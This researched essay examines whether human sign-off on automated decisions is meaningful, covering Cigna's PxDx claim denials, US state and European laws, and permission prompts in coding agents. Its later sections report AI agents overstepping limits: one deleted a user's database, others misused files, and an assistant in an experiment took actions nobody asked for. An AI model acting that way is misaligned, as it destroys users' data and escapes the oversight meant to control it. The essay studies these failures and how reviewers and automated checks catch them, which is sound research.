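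- The second was that Cigna had breached its duty under ERISA to follow the terms of the plans. It survived for three plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas.
- The third was that Cigna had broken California's law against unfair business practices. It survived for Dababneh and Abbas, but Rentsch had sued too late.

The other three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not pursue the second and third claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that their records contained none of the letters that follow a PxDx denial, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against this.

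In the second claim, the plaintiffs say their plans promised that decisions on medical necessity would be made "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the system. Drozd disagreed because, in his view, the plain language of the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

Review time came up under the third claim. Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It doesn't specify how long they must take. But Drozd wrote that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. He treated the short time as a reason to think the doctors had not made the decisions at all.

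The word "allegedly" matters because, at this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would violate the law. Such a ruling does not decide the merits, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out. Drozd did not find that anyone spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. The plaintiffs took that figure from ProPublica's article, so the ruling is not a second source for it.

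The case has moved slowly since then. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The filing names only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs. If Abbas has left the case, Dababneh is the only named plaintiff with a surviving claim under California law. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone whose claims PxDx denied. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna in Connecticut, *Snyder*, shares witnesses and documents with this one. Those documents could show where the 1.2-second average came from.

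### State laws on human review

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, strengthened the section that Drozd applied. The law bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies even if an insurer describes its system as simple sorting software.

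The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a medical director to "individually review the denial" before an insurer refuses a claim as medically unnecessary, however the insurer arrived at the proposed denial. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, the director must also exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The same duties apply when an insurer refuses to authorise treatment in advance. An early version of the bill, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025), would have banned the use of artificial intelligence to deny claims.

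The Arizona Senate (2025) narrowed the bill before it passed. An earlier draft also covered denials of experimental treatments and other denials that required medical judgment. The law took effect on 1 July 2026 (Arizona Medical Association, *Keeping Healthcare Human*, 2026), so there has been little time to gather evidence of its effects.

| Law | Who must decide | Individual review required? | Independent judgment required? | Minimum time |
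|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1367.01(e) | Licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| California, SB 1120 | The same | Yes, of the patient's history and circumstances | Not in those words | None |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | Medical director | Yes | Yes | None |

Older rules can also apply to batch denials. California's insurance regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of claims. Maryland requires doctors who review claims for group health plans to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a director who only rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying.

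State laws don't cover every patient, because ERISA overrides most state rules on employee benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance. Drozd held that section 1367.01(e) falls within this exception, since it prevents insurers from selling a cheaper policy under which someone other than a health professional decides what is necessary. But many large employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, and state insurance laws generally don't apply to those plans.

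### Telling a review from a signature

A signature is weak evidence of any of this, and Arizona has stopped requiring one for some denials. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that since September 2025, a medical director no longer has to sign a refusal to authorise treatment in advance. The insurer must instead keep a record of which director was responsible, and the letter must give specific reasons. This tells an inspector whom to question, but not whether that person reviewed the case. (European data protection law raises the same problem when it asks whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful.)

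The inspector could start by dividing each director's paid hours by the number of denials she signed. An average of 9.5 seconds per denial rules out individual review of medical records, but an average of five minutes doesn't prove that she reviewed them, because she may have spent some of that time on other work. System logs can provide more evidence by recording whether she opened each patient's record and signed each denial separately. She could still open every record without reading it, and she could meet a legal minimum of five minutes per denial without reading the records either.

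Good decisions are harder to fake. Suppose, in an invented example, that the software proposes 100,000 denials and the directors refuse to sign 10 of them. That alone could mean the software is nearly perfect, so the inspector asks independent doctors to check a random sample of the signed denials against the full medical records. They find that 5% were wrong, which means about 5,000 wrong denials got through. The directors therefore caught at most 10 of about 5,010 wrong denials, or 0.2%, so their review added almost nothing, whatever the logs show.

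Seeded test items could provide similar evidence more quickly. The insurer could add proposed denials for invented patients whose records clearly justify the treatment, and block the denial letters. A director who looked only at the codes would sign these denials. But the insurer would have to attach complete records to both real and test cases, or she would learn to recognise the tests.

Appeals are a poor substitute for checking a random sample of denials. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, or 15,000 of 300,000. If half of those appeals succeeded, they would reveal 7,500 wrong denials and leave the other 285,000 denials unexamined. People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a large bill, so the share of appeals that succeed may not match the share of all denials that are wrong.

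### Are some denials too routine to review?

The best defence of batch denials is that a doctor has nothing to add to some of them. If a plan covers chemical peels only for certain skin conditions and the bill lists none of them, the claim can be denied from the codes alone. Software compares codes more reliably than people do, and researchers in the Toronto chemotherapy simulation recommended barcodes for routine identity checks for the same reason. Doctors could spend the time saved on difficult claims.

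The defence fails if codes leave out facts that matter. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose case ProPublica reported, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, which confirmed the deficiency. The American Medical Association (2025) made a related objection in a letter to Cigna about another programme, which adjusts payments for office visits. It argued that diagnosis codes can't replace the medical record in judging how complex a visit was. Neither example shows how often PxDx is wrong, because van Terheyden is one patient and the association was addressing the complexity of visits, not whether tests were necessary.

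Cigna's position in the lawsuit is also somewhat at odds with this defence. Cigna argues that the plaintiffs can't represent everyone with a PxDx denial because the circumstances differ "from claim to claim". It could reply that the reasons differ but the codes still reveal them in each case. Checking a sample of claims could test this.

Independent doctors would need to review a random sample of denials for each of the 50 or so procedures, using full medical records. The sample should also include some paid claims, and the reviewers should not know which claims Cigna denied, so that they can't repeat its decisions. If they found no errors in 300 denials for a procedure, the true error rate would probably be below 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/300). Fifty procedures would require 15,000 reviews, not counting the paid claims. At five minutes each, those reviews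 would take 1,250 hours, a twentieth of the time needed to review two months of denials individually, though reading the records thoroughly would probably take more than five minutes per case.

Cigna's public statements include no such sample. The 94% of claims paid automatically can't substitute for one, because that figure doesn't show whether the other 6% should have been denied.

The sample would also help to show whether individual review is worth its cost. In money alone, it is worthwhile if

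e · h · V > k

where e is the share of proposed denials that are wrong, h is the share of those that a review would catch, V is the value of the claim and k is the cost of the review. Suppose that a five-minute review costs $12.50 and catches 80% of wrong denials, and that each claim is worth $350. Review then pays for itself if more than about 4.5% of the proposed denials are wrong. At $300 per review, close to what former executives said a full denial could cost, it would never pay for itself, and an insurer that had to review every denial might go back to paying small claims unseen. The formula leaves out the months that patients spend on appeals and the tests they may avoid after an unexpected bill, both of which strengthen the case for review.

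Arizona law requires individual review of even the most obvious case, so batch denials would be illegal there even if the error rate were low. A low error rate would be an argument for changing the law, or for plans that openly tell patients that software decides some claims, but it would not justify promising patients a doctor's decision when the doctor only signs the denial.

More review time may not be the best remedy for a procedure with a high error rate. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor considered his case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. If the second doctor was applying Cigna's policy correctly, the policy was at fault, and changing it would help every patient in the same position without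 lengthening reviews.

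## European rules on meaningful human review

California and Arizona regulate how a doctor must review an insurance denial. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the treatment of a decision initially depends on whether a person took part in it, and decisions in which nobody did are restricted. An organisation can therefore have a legal reason to employ a reviewer even if it does not care what the reviewer finds.

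### Article 22 and the token reviewer

EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces the wording of Article 22. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, as a loan refusal might. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

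Suppose a bank's software proposes to refuse a loan application and an employee confirms the refusal. If she reviews it meaningfully, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. But if she confirms whatever the software proposes, the decision still counts as solely automated, and the bank needs one of the three exceptions. EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 state that an organisation can't avoid it "by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), quotes these guidelines in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document.

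If the bank's review counts as meaningful, the applicant loses his right under Article 22 to have a person look at the refusal, because a person is supposed to have done so already.

Adding a human reviewer at the end of a process doesn't always take it outside the rules on solely automated decisions. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

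The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

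A British employer with too few reviewers can therefore often admit that its decisions are automated and offer the safeguards, which is more honest than a token review. But the change weakens the legal pressure to pay for review time.

### The regulators' test

According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), EU regulators have consistently required the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Dutch data protection authority (AP), citing the guidelines, adds that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data, which can include information the software never had. For example, if an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, the reviewer may notice that he had a dentist's appointment. The AP acknowledges that nobody has fully defined "meaningful" and that there are few court decisions.

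The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a more detailed test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
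- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

She should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision, as a sign-off does. A review that someone requests afterwards is a separate safeguard, which the ICO calls human intervention. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives organisations one month to act on such a request, or up to three if the case is complex. That leaves more time for checking, but the person may already have lost the job or the loan.

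The ICO applied the test to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. Most employers told it that their software only supported decisions, since a manager chose the candidates. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green. Managers had been trained to review every score but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. It says it often saw signs of this behaviour but doesn't say how many employers it examined, so the findings don't show how common the problem is.

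Average review time would not reveal this problem. Suppose a manager spends three hours on 200 applications and gives each of the 20 green ones eight minutes. The other 180 get less than seven seconds each, yet the average is 54 seconds.

The ICO's test also limits how much time an organisation can save by hurrying cases to which its software gives high confidence scores. These cases still need a real review, even if the scores are a good guide to the software's errors.

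### Article 14 of the AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

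A provider could satisfy Article 14 with a clear screen and a stop button, and the deployer could still allow only ten seconds per case. DLA Piper points out that deployers control how much time reviewers have and how their productivity is measured. "Necessary support" in Article 26 might include enough time for review, but the article doesn't mention time.

Article 14 sets the number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not set a minimum time for these checks.

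These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

| High-risk systems | Examples | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
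| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so an employer who uses recruitment software in the EU already has to avoid token reviews.

Many sign-offs in other fields fall outside both laws. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about people, and a coding agent's request to delete a database normally doesn't involve such a decision. Nor is the agent high-risk under the AI Act just because it can do damage. The Act also excludes military systems, so it would not apply to a Patriot missile crew.

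### What the texts say about time and workload

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight recommends "appropriate and sufficient time for review" without giving a figure, and states that it offers no legal interpretation. The AP argues that having less time makes a review less meaningful, but that there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. The ICO's five criteria don't mention time, but its advice for audits, *Human review*, tells organisations to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and to have enough staff for reviewers to take appropriate time.

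The most detailed advice is in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026). It recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. This comes close to protected review time, though it does not mention interruptions such as phone calls from colleagues. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance.

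| Text | Status | Time per review | Workload | Interruptions or other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Binding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EDPS paper, 2025 | Advice | "Sufficient" | Avoid overload | Not mentioned |
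| EDPS checklist, 2026 | Voluntary self-assessment | "Realistic" | Maximum per shift, no figure | No other tasks during oversight |
| AP consultation, 2025 | Draft advice | "Enough", no ideal unit | Warns against daily targets | Not mentioned |
| ICO guidance, 2026 | Draft advice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ICO audit advice | Advice | "Appropriate" | "Manageable" | Not mentioned |

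None of these texts sets a minimum review time or a caseload limit, and none legally requires protected review time. A regulator could still treat a very short review time as evidence that the review was not meaningful, but would have to argue this case by case.

The advice may become firmer in Britain. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO's guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. The new Article 22D also lets the government specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. The government could use that power to set a minimum review time for a particular kind of decision.

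Elsewhere, EU law limits airport X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, but that rule sets no minimum time for each check. A single minimum review time for all automated decisions would be hard to defend because checks vary so much in length.

The AP suggests a more practical approach, measuring how much time reviewers need before the system goes into use. An organisation could then set its own review time for each kind of decision, and an inspector could hold it to that time. The reviewers being timed must be free to take as long as they want. If they already work under a daily target, their times will mostly reflect that target.

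The AP worries about quotas that set a minimum number of decisions per day, while the EDPS recommends a maximum. But a manager can easily turn a maximum of 60 cases into an expectation of 60. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

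### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that rules like these can do harm even if organisations follow them. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He claims that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that they accept wrong recommendations and often override right ones. He also claims that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person overseeing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person.

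This objection applies especially to Article 22, because its restrictions no longer apply to a decision once the reviewer passes the regulators' test. The ICO's five criteria concern the reviewer's authority, training and conduct, not how many errors she catches. She could meet all five and still miss most of the wrongful refusals, and the people affected would have lost their right to human intervention under Article 22.

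Some of the EDPS's examples support Green's first claim. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it. More time might have helped these doctors, but it would probably have helped less in a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre, which included experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

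The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that relying on human operators alone can legitimise defective systems. Its checklist advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

### Can better conditions answer the objection?

One reply is that Green's first claim is too general. People often fail at oversight because they lack time, information or practice, which organisations can provide. For example, extra seconds helped people reject some wrong predictions about students' results, and trained airport screeners caught most fictional threats. These results show that people can do some kinds of checking well enough to be useful, but not that a benefits officer can spot a wrongly refused claim.

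Whether an imperfect reviewer is better than none depends on what the agency would do without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of these but wrongly overturns 10 good decisions, which leaves 80 errors. If the agency would otherwise have used the software alone, the reviewer has prevented 20 errors. But if caseworkers without the software would have made 60 errors, and the agency could adopt the software only because it promised a reviewer, then using the software with a reviewer has added 20 errors. Green is worried about this second situation.

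Green's proposal would let agencies rely on human oversight if they justify using the algorithm, provide evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and get public approval before they begin. He and the defenders of well-designed review could therefore agree on a system that had passed a realistic test. They would still disagree about untested systems. Green has the better argument about these, because the experiments on AI advice give little reason to assume that an untested reviewer will catch most errors.

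### Evidence a deployer would need

A deployer could take past cases for which independent experts have established the right answer and randomly assign each case to the software alone, to people alone, or to people who review the software's proposals. For each group, it would count the harmful decisions that got through and the good ones that were overturned. The comparison with people alone is essential because it shows whether adopting the software makes decisions worse.

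The trial should also vary the time per case. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of wrong proposals in one minute, 65% in three, 80% in six and 82% in ten. Six minutes would then be a sensible allowance, and a reviewer with five hours of protected review time a day could handle 50 cases. If 500 cases arrive each day, the deployer needs ten reviewers. With only four, it can properly review 200 cases and would have to hire more people, let the other 300 wait, or treat them openly as automated decisions where the law allows.

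Some reviewers in the trial should work at their usual desks, with the usual calls and messages, and others in protected time. A trial held only in a quiet room would overstate how well people review in an ordinary office. Comparing the two groups would show how much protected time improves review.

Once the system is in use, an organisation can seed test items among the real cases to check whether reviewers still catch errors at the same rate. The AP and the ICO call this "mystery shopping", and the EDPS recommends recording the accuracy and speed of each response. Estimating one reviewer's catch rate reliably takes many test items. The AP also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. An organisation can reduce that risk by using the results to adjust caseloads and screens before it uses them to judge individuals.

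European law doesn't require a deployer to run such a trial. Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers to describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, but they could write that description without measuring how many errors their reviewers catch.

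## Permission prompts in coding agents

European law rarely applies to the commands a coding agent runs, so the companies that make agents mostly decide when a person has to approve an action. Sign-off usually takes the form of a permission prompt, where the user reads the proposed action and allows or refuses it. Claude Code, the agent described in the first section that deleted Grigorev's database, is made by Anthropic. In manual mode, it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

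When a permission prompt appears, the user is usually doing something else, since the agent is meant to work by itself. The prompt interrupts her other work and also asks for her sign-off. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person who has to oversee the agent also wants its task finished. To judge one step, she has to keep track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. She has no deadline, but the agent stands idle until she answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent will keep asking for approval.

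### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It attributed approval fatigue to the number of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a rate of 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase, which could come from greater user fatigue, better agents or a different way of counting.

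Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex. The rate alone is poor evidence for that, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. If far fewer than 3% of requests are dangerous, most of the commands users refuse are harmless ones they rejected for another reason, such as the agent heading in the wrong direction.

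Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those the agent presents for approval. This suggests that they do read some requests. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, even if she sees no danger in it, so we can't use the gap between 39% and 3% to estimate how many dangerous commands people miss.

The approval rate also leaves out commands that users are no longer asked to approve. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Some of these users may be working in an isolated environment where little can go wrong, while others are presumably tired of the prompts.

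### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also ran a direct test, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each tester's session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

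Anthropic compared the testers with its automated check, a second AI model that examines proposed actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic published the totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement, and the other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
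| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. With this many testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain the gap. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% is weak evidence of how well the check catches other kinds of dangerous commands.

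Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users do, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their decision bias (c) about 1.5. They would have been poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very ready to approve. An earlier version of the check needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees, so the check doesn't seem to have reached 89% by blocking everything.

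The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so might time on task, which increased along with the number of prompts. As with the airport screeners, the testers may also have become more willing to approve without losing sensitivity. If they kept refusing 3% of harmless prompts, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, but if that share dropped to about 0.5%, their d′ didn't change and only their willingness to approve increased.

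Anthropic also doesn't say that it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. If so, part of the measured decline reflects differences between testers, and a careful person's performance would drop by less.

### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers had no database of their own to lose, so someone who noticed the danger could reasonably have approved the command anyway, because destroying a test environment hurts nobody. Real users would presumably take more care. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and they didn't have the colleagues and deadlines that a programmer has at work.

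Some evidence suggests that higher stakes don't lead to closer review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, included 65 people who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. The survey relied on self-reports, and these developers may have had other safeguards, such as separate test systems.

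Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checking.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to reach a production system. Also, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged automated-checking sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes could have had the same overall rate of serious harm.

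Anthropic benefits from fewer permission prompts because it sells the agent, and it promotes automated checking partly because agents can then work for hours without a person. It reports that, among business customers who adopted automated checking, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This commercial interest doesn't make the figures false, and Anthropic has also published unflattering ones. In March it disclosed that the check had missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. No one independent of Anthropic has repeated the test with 1,053 testers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) and similar news reports relay the company's figures, so they don't confirm them.

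### No group had protected review time

Anthropic wanted to know whether automated checking was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". It doesn't describe a group of testers who reviewed the commands in protected review time, with no coding to do and no time limit on each one. The test is therefore good evidence that people who check prompts in the middle of other work miss a great deal, but it can't show how much of that is due to the interruption.

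According to the March post, the automated check is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action manually, and it is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Reviewing 100 of them in protected time, at 30 seconds each, would take 50 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands. The agent would also have to wait whenever a prompt arrived outside the reserved period. Reserving time makes more sense for a few consequential requests, but somebody first has to separate them from the rest.

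### How programmers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

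The interviews show how time pressure and competing demands affect the review of permission prompts. One programmer with three hours left to finish a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another often approved prompts without much thought when rushing to finish. A third preferred granting blanket permission to reviewing every prompt because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These programmers understood what the prompts were for but had decided that reading them took too much time and effort.

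People also don't spread their attention evenly. About three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to save effort and would make low average attention less worrying, but it only works if people can recognise a dangerous request at a glance. Grigorev's request looked like the last step of a clean-up he had asked for, so it would not have stood out as unexpected.

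People probably describe themselves too favorably in self-reports. In the same study, 73% of survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves to a researcher, said they understood only partly or not at all. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited partly through online groups about AI agents. Nearly half of them may believe that they read requests carefully and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

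In the *From Delegation to Action Approval* survey, 61% of the developers who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Not knowing how to review therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. One possible reason for the difference is that programmers can read finished code when it suits them, whereas a prompt arrives when the agent needs an answer.

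Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from past approvals can turn a lapse of attention into a permanent rule. This happens, for example, when someone clicks "allow" two hundred times because she is tired and the software treats those clicks as her preference.

### Lost files and prompts nobody saw

Surveys and simulations do not show whether poor review leads to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from the issue pages where users report software faults. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

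The researchers judged that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide (some reports involved both). Most of the 105 cases therefore had no prompt for the user to misread. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue as well, since users turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

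If frequent prompts lead people to switch them off, studies that measure only how well people answer prompts understate the damage from asking too often. Even a reviewer who catches only one dangerous command in seven catches more than one who has switched the prompts off.

The 31 uninformative prompts raise a different problem, because a prompt typically shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. Someone asked to approve a project's set-up script sees its name, which looks routine whatever the script contains. Protected review time helps only if the reviewer uses it to open the script, or if the prompt lists the files that will change.

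The reports can't show how often any of this happens, because users rarely report prompts they read properly and the study doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The study also has no category for users who saw a clear warning and clicked "allow" anyway, which is the mistake Anthropic's test measured.

### Asking every time or setting rules beforehand

If people answer prompts badly mid-task, they might do better by deciding in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently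 deleting an old timesheet.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

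| | Approve every action | Automated review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that approved every action individually (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between the rules group and the automated review group was smaller, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

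The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted, which they had hoped to avoid. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan can't say why this group approved more readily than the others. Setting rules may have made people feel that the dangerous part was over, but that is a guess. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, though the result was similar without them.

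Before the simulated day began, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle various actions. Participants in the rules group later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for unrequested actions that they had said the assistant should never take. This supports the warning by Salerno and colleagues about inferring preferences from clicks.

The second group is the most informative about interruptions. Automated review nearly halved the number of prompts, and people spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they did not catch more of the unrequested actions. They may have taken longer only because the remaining prompts were harder, and with groups this small, a difference of ten points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result does not support the hope that fewer prompts will automatically lead to better answers.

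This "automated review" also differed from the check in Claude Code, because it never blocked anything. People made the final decision about every unrequested action in the first two groups, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether a person or a model is the better judge.

People who approved every action caught about 60% here, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Several differences could explain this. Participants had no task besides supervising the assistant, each prompt described the action in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions were bad, which gave participants more reason to look for trouble than a single bad action in a long session would. Having no other task resembles protected review time, but Yan gave everyone this condition, so its effect remains unknown. The unrequested actions were also much milder than a dangerous command, and some participants may have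 welcomed the lounge pass.

### Automated checking becomes the default

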